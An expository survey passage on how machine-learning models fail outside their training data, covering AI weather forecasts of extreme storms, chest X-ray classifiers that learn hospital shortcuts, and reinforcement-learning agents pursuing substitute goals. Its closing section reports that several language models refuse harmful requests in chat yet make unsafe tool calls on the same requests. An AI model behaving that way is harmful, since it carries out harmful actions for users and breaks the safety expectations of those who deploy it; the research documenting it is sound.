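Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a model can learn about strong storms from weaker ones. From the training data of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, they removed every snapshot with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa, which was 25% of the data. Pressures that low roughly correspond to Categories 3 to 5 on the wind-speed scale, which runs from 1 to 5. They also prepared four comparison sets and trained five networks on each of the five sets. They tested the networks on the 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that stayed below 970 hPa in ERA5 for at least 12 hours, which they treat as Category 5.

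| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A random 25%, keeping all strong cyclones | About the same |
| All strong tropical cyclones (25%) | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific only | Storms there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Storms there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

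Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical case. The researchers ran 255 forecasts of Lee for each training set, from slightly different starting conditions. With the full training data, almost all the forecasts showed Lee's pressure dropping below 970 hPa, but about a day later than it did. Every forecast from the model trained without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first and then staying above 980 hPa for the five days. A forecaster who relied on that model would have expected a Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecast was wrong.

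The networks trained without strong cyclones also weakened storms that were already strong at the start of the forecast. They moved unfamiliar pressures back towards the range seen in training, much as the video models did with unfamiliar ball speeds. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable. These networks predicted storm paths about as well as the other networks and matched them on Category 1 and 2 cyclones and on average global weather, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

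Weak and strong cyclones obey the same equations, but FourCastNet extrapolated incorrectly from weaker storms to stronger ones. A model with the equations built in can extrapolate to higher intensities, which FourCastNet did not learn to do from weaker storms alone.

The experiment may exaggerate the failure because the removal also biased the remaining data. Training required two further time steps after each snapshot, so Sun and colleagues also had to drop snapshots from up to 12 hours before a storm crossed 988 hPa. This removed storms at 990 hPa that were about to deepen but kept those that levelled off or weakened. A network could correctly learn from the remaining data that storms stop deepening near 988 hPa. A real weather record has no such cut-off, so the effect may be smaller for a model trained on all the available data.

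### What carried over from other storms

The results for single ocean basins are more encouraging. The network forecast strong storms in a basin where it had trained only on weak ones. It could have learned a separate rule for each ocean, because its inputs identify locations indirectly, for instance through the shape of the land. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, it did about as well as the network trained on the full dataset.

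The network needed to train on strong tropical cyclones, not just on other storms with low pressure. The data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. But contrasts between warm and cold air drive those storms, whereas heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, and the two kinds of storm differ in how pressure relates to wind.

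Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed gradient-wind balance, which relates the wind in a cyclone to its pressure field:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and f is the Coriolis parameter, which depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. At 50 km from the centre of a Category 1 storm, with winds of 35 metres per second at 20 degrees latitude, V²/r is 14 times fV. Weaker cyclones therefore give a network examples of the term that matters most in strong ones. Yet the forecasts violated the balance within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the network had trained on strong cyclones. The violation cannot explain why only one of the networks failed to forecast intense storms, and a loss that enforced the balance might not correct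 that failure.

### Records of heat, cold and wind

Outside such experiments, AI models often do well on extremes that have precedents. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) cites evidence that Google DeepMind's GraphCast identified extreme heat and cold more reliably than ECMWF's physics-based model HRES at most lead times (how far in advance a forecast is made).

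In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) counted a value as a record if it was hotter, colder or windier than anything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 over land, excluding Antarctica. Heat records made up only about 0.09% of all the cells and times they examined.

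The study compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted to run on ECMWF's operational data. Over all weather in 2020, the AI models were generally more accurate than HRES, except Pangu-Weather on temperature. On record-breaking events, HRES was more accurate than every AI model at nearly all lead times, with the largest advantage in short forecasts. The same was true in 2018.

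The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. If a model never predicted anything above the old record, an event that broke it by 3 degrees would produce an error of at least 3 degrees. Zhang and colleagues say the models behave as if they had a soft cap of this kind. HRES had a nearly constant error for cold records and only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind.

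Choosing events by what happened can favour a model that predicts extremes too often. To check for this, the researchers also selected cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES was again more accurate. It was also more accurate than the operational AI models when the researchers judged them all against the same reference data.

The operational GraphCast was trained on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021, which include the 2020 test year, but it still did worse than HRES on that year's record-breaking events. This model's failure therefore can't be explained only by events missing from its training data. At least some of it must come from how little the rare events influenced training, or from the loss function.

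### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

Weather that sets a record in one place can be ordinary in another. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, studied the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100-by-100-km area around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that area in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm, but FuXi predicted only about 25 mm.

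The researchers distinguish two ways a model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data for that place. It can extrapolate, working out the stronger storm's effect from weaker storms in the same place, or translocate, applying what it learned from equally strong storms elsewhere. Translocation was possible here because the training data contained many storms of the same type, with at least as much rain, elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere.

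To test which one GraphCast used, they trained it further on ten years of data, capping the rainfall of similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm per 12 hours and leaving the Dubai data unchanged. The model's rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly and its global accuracy hardly changed.

This is good evidence that GraphCast applies a common rule to different places. It is weaker evidence against extrapolation, because capping the data replaced heavy rainfall with false values instead of removing it, which taught the model that even a very wet storm produces no more than 30 mm. A model that had originally extrapolated from weaker storms could learn the same false limit. Leaving the strong storms out of the loss, without changing their rainfall, would be a cleaner test.

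The soft cap that Zhang and colleagues found is an average over many thousands of records, so GraphCast's forecast for a single event, the Dubai storm, could go far above the local maximum without contradicting it. Translocation evidently works in some cases without removing the general bias. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai storm quite accurately, so the AI models had no advantage there.

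GraphCast did much worse on the heaviest rain in the Northern Hemisphere. Sun and colleagues examined five storms of the same type as Dubai's, each with at least 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. The five-day forecasts predicted only 30 to 60 mm. The training data contained a similar storm with 126 mm, so a lack of storms this strong cannot explain the error. The rarity of such storms and the way the model was scored during training may both have contributed.

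### How squared error flattens peaks

Most of the AI models above minimise squared error or something similar, which rewards cautious forecasts. Suppose 60 mm of rain will fall on one of two neighbouring grid cells, with equal chances, while the other stays dry. A forecast that picks one cell is right half the time and wrong by 60 mm on both cells the other half, so its total squared error averages 3,600. A forecast of 30 mm on both cells always has a total squared error of 1,800, so training favours it, even though neither cell will get 30 mm.

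FuXi's forecasts for the Dubai storm show this effect. It predicted 44 mm of rain one day ahead but about 25 mm five days ahead. The storm was equally rare in the training data for both forecasts, but its location and strength were less certain five days ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to smoothing. They also point to spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail.

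Smoothing explains why the AI models predicted too few records. If the old record in the example were 33 mm, the smoothed forecast would never predict a new one. But smoothing alone cannot explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records, a point that Zhang and colleagues do not discuss. On the cell where the rain falls, the smoothed forecast is always 30 mm too low. The forecast that picks one cell is right half the time and 60 mm too low otherwise, so its average shortfall is the same but its squared error is twice as large. HRES is like the forecast that picks one cell, because it produces a single realistic course of events. If the AI models had captured as much of the predictable weather as HRES and merely smoothed it, they would have beaten HRES even on the records, so they must have missed something predictable about these events.

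### Probabilistic models on 178 cyclones

Probabilistic models avoid the incentive to smooth. They produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each describe one possible course of the weather. Many of them train on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|

Here y is what happened, x is one ensemble member's forecast and x′ is another's. Lower scores are better, and the second term lowers the score when members differ. In the rain example, a large ensemble in which half the members put 60 mm on one cell and half put it on the other scores 15 per cell, while an ensemble in which every member predicts 30 mm for each cell scores 30.

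In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three probabilistic models (GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN) on 178 tropical cyclones and compared them with IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They scored each ensemble by how much probability it gave to the cyclone's actual position. The comparison covers only storms that enough members of each ensemble predicted.

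| Model and period | Storms compared | Better position forecast than IFS-ENS |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3, 2021–2023 | 106 | 58% |
| GenCast, 2021–2023 | 106 | 68% |
| GenCast (operational version), 2025 | 41 | 78% |
| FGN, 2025 | 41 | about 90% |

In 2025, FGN and GenCast also improved on IFS-ENS more around cyclones than globally, as measured by CRPS. Both models preserved much of the relationship between strong wind and low pressure. The rank correlation between wind speed and pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis of the actual weather.

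FGN and GenCast did less well on intensity. They underestimated peak winds in short- and medium-range forecasts, while IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of ECMWF's analysis. Neither FGN nor GenCast minimises squared error, so the smoothing described above is unlikely to be the main reason.

These results are consistent with the FourCastNet experiment. The test included every cyclone that reached Category 1, so most of the storms were no stronger than those in the training data. Also, a cyclone's path depends mainly on large-scale winds, which are not rare, and FourCastNet predicted paths well even without strong cyclones in training.

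Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models to have similar difficulties with record-breaking weather, because these models learn from the same reanalysis. This may be too pessimistic for heat, since *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that the newer probabilistic models now forecast record-breaking heat better than numerical models do.

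### A reanalysis with weak storms

Part of the error in intensity comes from the training data, ERA5, so a network that reproduced it perfectly would still make storms too weak. ERA5 relies on a physics-based model with a resolution of about 31 km, which is too coarse to represent the strongest winds near a cyclone's centre. Five to seven cyclones reach Category 5 each year, or 30 to 42 in six years, but only 20 in six years of ERA5 met the Category 5 threshold that Sun and colleagues used for that dataset.

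Developers trained FGN and the operational GenCast first on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's operational analyses, which contain stronger winds. Chalumeau and colleagues found that both models' winds and pressures nevertheless stayed closer to those in ERA5. This suggests that the bias came from ERA5 but does not prove it, since the researchers did not train a version without ERA5.

Better labels seem to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on global weather analyses and a database of historical cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were on average as accurate as forecasts that leading operational models made at least a day later. Its input data were far coarser than those of regional physics-based models. Coarse weather data therefore contain useful information about a storm's strength,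 even if they understate it.

The model can also run ensembles of up to 1,000 members. If a dangerous outcome has a 1-in-200 chance, a 50-member ensemble has only a 22% chance of including it, compared with more than 99% for 1,000 members. The larger ensemble helps only if the model can produce that outcome.

### Simulated extremes

Several groups have used physics-based models to produce the extremes missing from the training data. Ordinary simulations are inefficient for this because most of the computing time goes into ordinary weather. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, reduced the computing time by using an AI model to choose which simulations to continue. They trained the AI model on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a simplified climate model, and then ran 400 PlaSim simulations side by side. At set times, the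 AI model forecast how hot each simulation would become. The algorithm copied those forecast to become hottest and stopped others, while keeping track of the probabilities.

Combining an AI model with the climate model PlaSim gave accurate estimates for heat waves as rare as one in 50,000 years, while an ordinary set of 400 simulations was accurate only up to about one in 50 years. For a heat wave expected once in 10,000 years, the combination reduced computation more than 100-fold by most measures, though only about 10-fold by one measure for France. The AI model by itself gave wrong frequencies even for heat waves expected about once a decade, but it could identify which simulations were heading towards extreme heat, and PlaSim's equations then simulated the heat waves.

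Another method starts from a real storm. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used gradient descent to find small changes in the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) that would turn it into a storm like Hurricane Sandy (2012). In the simulation, Fiona followed a path similar to Sandy's, and its pressure fell more than 20 hPa lower. They obtained similar results for four other Atlantic hurricanes. Whether such a storm is realistic depends on the weather model that produces it.

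Both groups suggest using their simulated events as training data, but neither tested whether this improves forecasts of real extremes. Sun and colleagues note two potential problems: a synthetic cyclone has to fit into a realistic global weather pattern, and a network trained repeatedly on its own output can deteriorate. The best evidence that extra examples would help is still the FourCastNet experiment, in which networks trained on strong cyclones could forecast them. However, those cyclones came from the reanalysis, not from a simulation of unprecedented weather.

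## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognise the hospital

Public collections of chest X-rays contain thousands of sick patients, but the scans come from only a few hospitals. Some of these hospitals have far more sick patients than others, so a classifier can score well by recognising where a scan came from. Researchers demonstrated this with a pneumonia classifier in 2018 and with COVID-19 classifiers in 2020.

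### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. According to labels based on radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

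Researchers trained a convolutional network to detect pneumonia on scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH. They measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia at the original hospitals and 77% in Indiana.

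The researchers also scored the classifier on each training hospital separately. The AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, both well below the pooled score. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861 on the pooled data.

### Why pooling raises the score

As a simpler example, suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 scans, with disease rates of 30% and 1%. Hospital A then has 300 sick and 700 healthy patients, and hospital B has 10 sick and 990 healthy. A classifier that recognises only the hospital gives every scan from A the same high score and every scan from B the same low one. The table shows how the scores of a random sick patient and a random healthy one compare.

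| Sick patient | Healthy patient | Share of pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | From B | 56.7% | Right |
| From the same hospital as the healthy patient | From A or B | 42.0% | Tie |
| From B | From A | 1.3% | Wrong |

A tie counts as half, so the pooled AUC is 0.567 + 0.420/2 ≈ 0.78. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.50. If the classifier also detected disease with an AUC of 0.80 within each hospital, and still ranked every scan from A above every scan from B, its pooled AUC would be 0.567 + 0.420 × 0.80 ≈ 0.90.

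The same calculation accounts for the pneumonia result. In nearly three quarters of the pairs in the pooled test, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy patient is from the NIH. A classifier that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, and had the measured AUCs of 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, would have a pooled AUC of about 0.93.

Most of the fall in Indiana therefore came from losing an advantage that had nothing to do with reading X-rays. The classifier's Indiana score of 0.815 was higher than its score within either training hospital, and higher than the Indiana scores of classifiers trained only on data from the NIH (0.725) or Mount Sinai (0.756). These figures alone do not show that the shortcut made the classifier worse at detecting pneumonia.

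A further experiment suggests that it can. Zech and colleagues selected groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals while keeping the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
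| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the classifier did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled data. With unequal rates, it did better on the pooled data and worse in Indiana, which suggests that it learned to recognise the hospital and learned less about pneumonia as a result. But the Indiana data contain only 39 pneumonia cases, so each Indiana score is uncertain by about 0.1 either way.

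To check that the images reveal their origin, the researchers trained another network to name the hospital. It was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH scans. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have been enough, because the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH scan, on average.

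The researchers' software labelled Mount Sinai scans by a looser standard than scans from the other two sources, counting a scan as positive if the report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Recognising Mount Sinai could therefore help a network predict positive labels, because the hospital had both sicker patients and looser labelling.

### COVID-19 cases from one source and healthy patients from another

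Early in the pandemic, many research groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of the training sets took positive cases from one source and negative cases from another. They built a similar dataset, with positive cases from a repository of 408 scans collected from scientific papers and websites, and negative cases from 112,120 NIH scans. A second dataset took all its scans from the Valencia region of Spain, which seemed fairer, but the 96,270 negative scans came from one hospital and the 1,596 positive ones from several, over a different period.

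DeGrave and colleagues trained classifiers on each dataset and tested them on both.

| Training data | AUC on new scans from the same sources | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, websites and the NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first classifier lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second about 60%.

The researchers then looked for the features responsible. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output, sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted left-right markers, image corners and arrows. The researchers also trained generative networks to make negative scans look positive and vice versa. These networks altered the appearance of the lungs, but also the markers and the brightness of the image borders, and the classifiers reliably misclassified the altered scans.

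Neither method proves that a particular mark matters, so the researchers edited scans by hand. When they swapped the text markers between one positive and one negative scan, the predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative scan rose from about one in a million to about one half. Swapping random patches of the same size changed it much less. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of another negative scan also raised the probability, though the classifier still classified the scan as negative.

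Simpler networks lost as much accuracy on the other dataset. So did networks tested with stricter labels, which counted a scan as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. These checks do not show whether a classifier that relied on the lungs would also do somewhat worse on scans processed differently.

Some of the accuracy that remained may also have come from shortcuts. In both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and patients' positions differed in similar ways between positive and negative scans. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from signs of disease. Their experiments show that shortcuts could explain much of the remaining accuracy, but do not measure how much actually came from them.

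### Missing combinations instead of a missing range

In the physical examples, the training data covered a limited range of some quantity, such as speed or air pressure, and the network failed beyond it. The X-ray training data instead lack certain combinations of source and diagnosis, such as COVID-19 patients scanned at the hospital that supplied the healthy ones, so a classifier can fail on scans from a new hospital even if they are not more extreme in any way. If source and diagnosis always match, the labels do not distinguish them, and group-robust training has no exceptions to give more weight. Like the surgeons' ink marks, the source can even predict the label better than the intended feature does, because some people who test positive for COVID-19 have no visible signs on an X-ray.

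Penalties on a model's weights do not resolve the ambiguity. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analyse linear models in which the designer cannot tell some genuine causes from shortcuts. Suppose a shortcut always equals a genuine cause whose correct weight is 1. Any two weights that sum to 1 then fit equally well. A penalty on the squared weights sets both to ½, so it weakens the genuine cause as much as the shortcut. A penalty on the weights' absolute values can leave all the weight on the shortcut.

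A large number of scans can also make a dataset seem more varied than it is. Zech and colleagues had 158,323 scans from only three hospital systems, and more scans from the same three would add little information about how hospitals differ. There is also no obvious way to measure how far a new hospital lies from the training data, as there was for the parabola. A classifier's error at a new hospital depends on which incidental features that hospital shares with the ones in the training data.

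The remedy is to include both sick and healthy patients from each hospital in the training data. The two pneumonia training hospitals already had both, so selecting existing scans to give them equal pneumonia rates was enough to close the gap with Indiana. The COVID-19 datasets needed new scans. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study supply both positive and negative cases. Janizek adds that changing the data had a large effect on performance, while changing the architecture had little.

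Developers can also look for shortcuts before they train a diagnostic classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one kind of difference, such as image sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative scans, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Finding no shortcut with this method rules out only the kinds of difference tested.

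### Testing by hospital

Scoring each hospital separately removes the benefit of recognising the hospital, but shortcuts can also exist within one. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the ward scans and 32.8% in the emergency department scans. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one set of images was stored with black and white reversed, which Zech and colleagues noticed only when they looked through the images afterwards.

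Testing a classifier at a new hospital can reveal only the shortcuts that fail there. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse itself. A classifier that relies on the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Testers would have to score patients without tubes separately to detect this problem.

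This weakness also affects standard benchmarks. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular OOD test sets leave the harmful correlations unchanged, so a network that relies on those correlations can still score well.

A fall in accuracy alone does not prove that a classifier relies on recognising the hospital, either. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, found that a COVID-19 classifier's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, collected over a longer period. Conversely, *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* reports little change at an unfamiliar hospital system, the US Veterans Healthcare Administration, for 13 of its 14 labels. The exception was enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the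 heart or the central part of the chest.

### The best classifier on average

An average over all patients at a new hospital can hide a classifier's failures on some of them. Suppose a shortcut works for 70% of patients there and misleads for the other 30%, and classifier A relies on it more than classifier B does.

| | Accuracy, first hospital | New hospital, 70% of patients | New hospital, other 30% | New hospital, average |
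|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 95% | 95% | 60% | 84.5% |
| Classifier B | 88% | 88% | 75% | 84.1% |

Classifier A has the better average at both hospitals, so a developer would choose it, although it is 15 percentage points worse for nearly a third of the new patients.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that such cases are common in standard tests. Researchers had often observed that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, and many took this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen and colleagues trained thousands of models and searched the OOD data for groups of examples on which the models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the OOD test set.

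In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, who led the research, says that the model that performs best on average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting. In the chest X-ray tests, models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with an enlarged cardiomediastinum or conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

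Such a search will always find some examples that the better models get wrong by chance. A group is more convincing if its members have something in common, as these patients do. The researchers also set aside examples that most models got wrong, to avoid mistaking difficult cases for shortcuts. Still, the method identifies the patients for whom a model fails but not the feature that caused the failure. It also needs correct diagnoses from the new hospital.

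A hospital choosing a classifier should therefore compare the candidates on its own patients, and check medically important groups separately, rather than rely only on a high average score from elsewhere. These comparisons are uncertain when a group is small, as with the 39 pneumonia cases in Indiana, and impossible when nobody has recorded which patients belong to the group.

### Infrared images of tissue

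Comparing hospitals or patient groups may also miss a simplicity bias that lowers accuracy in all of them. Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, found an example in images of prostate tissue. They photographed the same tissue sections in ordinary colour after staining, as pathologists do, and in ten bands of infrared light, which carry information about proteins, fats and other molecules. They trained the same type of network to detect tumours in each kind of image and tested it on new patients.

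The infrared images should have been more useful, but accuracy was 76.4% with them and 83.9% with the stained images. To check whether the infrared images lacked some necessary information, the researchers used another network to convert them into artificial stained images. A classifier trained on these reached 83.2%. The infrared images therefore contained the information, but the conversion network had learned from matching pairs of infrared and stained images, so the result doesn't show that tumour labels alone were enough to learn it.

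The infrared classifier had made little use of the structure of the tissue. When Oh and colleagues averaged away the spatial detail, leaving one spectrum per image, and retrained the network, test accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. The same treatment lowered the stained-image classifier's accuracy by more than 20 points. They attribute the failure to simplicity bias: the spectrum was an easy feature that predicted tumours fairly well, so the network relied on it instead of shapes and textures.

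The spectrum is a real sign of disease, unlike a hospital's metal token. The problem resembles Shah and colleagues' noisy linear coordinate, which also lowered accuracy on ordinary test data. Existing methods for making networks more robust did not solve the problem. Oh and colleagues say this is because the methods were designed for colour photographs. The study covers only one kind of tissue, so it is unclear how common the failure is in other scientific images. An accuracy of 76% might have seemed acceptable without stained images of the same tissue for comparison.

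## Agents and chat models trained in too few situations

A classifier that relies on the wrong feature gives wrong answers, but an agent (a system that chooses actions) can also skilfully pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers first showed this in a simple video game. A related problem has since appeared in language models, which refuse harmful requests in conversation but carry out some of them when given tools.

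### A coin at the end of every level

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by making it more likely to repeat actions that lead to more reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. All 100,000 computer-generated training levels had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

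The agent still picked up many coins because they lay on its route. *CoinRun* (2023), a repeat of the experiment, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent's small advantage may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it. Someone who saw only the 59% figure might conclude that the agent had partly learned to collect coins.

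Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for this failure, in which the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. They contrast it with capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

### Why the reward could not separate the two goals

Suppose one designer rewards the agent for touching the coin and another rewards it for reaching the end of the level. In the training levels the coin is at the end, so every run earns the same reward under both schemes. Training uses only these rewards, so it would change the agent in the same way for either designer. Which goal the agent learns therefore depends on its inductive bias.

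The agent's skills did generalize, because obstacles differed from level to level and it had to learn ways of getting past them that work almost anywhere. But the 100,000 levels gave it no evidence about whether the coin mattered.

The agent had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and showing or hiding the coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it went straight through all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Apparently, the actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to give high estimates at the wall, and neither had learned about the coin.

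Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test to tell a wrong goal from incompetence. A path shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward and

p_agent(path) > p_device(path),

where p_agent is the probability of the path averaged over possible goals, and p_device is its probability averaged over fixed rules for responding to what is nearby. On a small grid, paths that led reliably to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. For paths that wandered at random from a new starting point, the figure was 0.07. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so the evidence about CoinRun comes from watching the agent.

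Agents in other games learned other substitute goals. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Like the video models that turned a blue ball into a blue square, it favoured colour over shape. Another agent earned reward for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although it needed only half the keys.

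### Moving the coin during training

Varying the coin's position in training largely solved the problem in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues also tested a maze where the target was a piece of cheese. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) tried a different kind of variation from theirs.

| Game | Position of the target in training | Result with the target anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Always at the end | Agent mostly ignores the coin |
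| CoinRun | Random in 2% of levels | Much better, and more random levels help further |
| CoinRun | Anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level | Agent finds the coin |
| Maze | Always in the top right corner | Agent goes to the corner |
| Maze | Anywhere in a region around that corner | Agent still favours the corner until the region is quite large |

Two percent of 100,000 levels is about 2,000 exceptions. Shah and colleagues' networks memorised that many and still relied on their shortcut, so the number of counterexamples does not by itself determine whether a model stops using a shortcut.

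Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that training can fail to correct an agent that pursues a substitute for the intended goal when the two goals rarely conflict in training. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the goals conflict in a share α of training levels. An agent that always pursues the substitute then gets an average reward at most α below the best possible. If training only gets within ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, it may produce such an agent. For example, with conflicts in 1% of levels, the agent could be within 0.01 of the best average and still fail completely if every level had a conflict. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and in CoinRun, conflicts in 2% of levels were enough to prevent most of it.

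Their remedy is to train the agent to minimise its worst-case regret. Regret in a level is the best achievable reward minus the reward the agent gets. One algorithm searches for levels where regret is high while the agent trains to reduce it. If the agent ignores the cheese, the search produces levels with the cheese away from the corner. An agent within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average reward on any mix of those levels. In grid-world experiments, current versions of this method misgeneralised less than ordinary training but did not always find the right policy. The method also needs a way to generate the conflicting levels and a correct reward in them, both of which a game designer has but the developer of a general-purpose assistant may lack.

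### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, mostly using example conversations. Many of these models now work as agents, calling tools that send messages, look up records or move money.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared plain chat with tool use. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each with a version for both settings. They used fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it asked for protected health data or lacked a required approval.

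| Model | Requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls on those same requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R's low figure is not reassuring, because the model called a tool on only 11% of all the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool versions also asked for particular tools by name, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having tools. A safety reminder in the model's instructions helped some models far more than others, cutting the second figure from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

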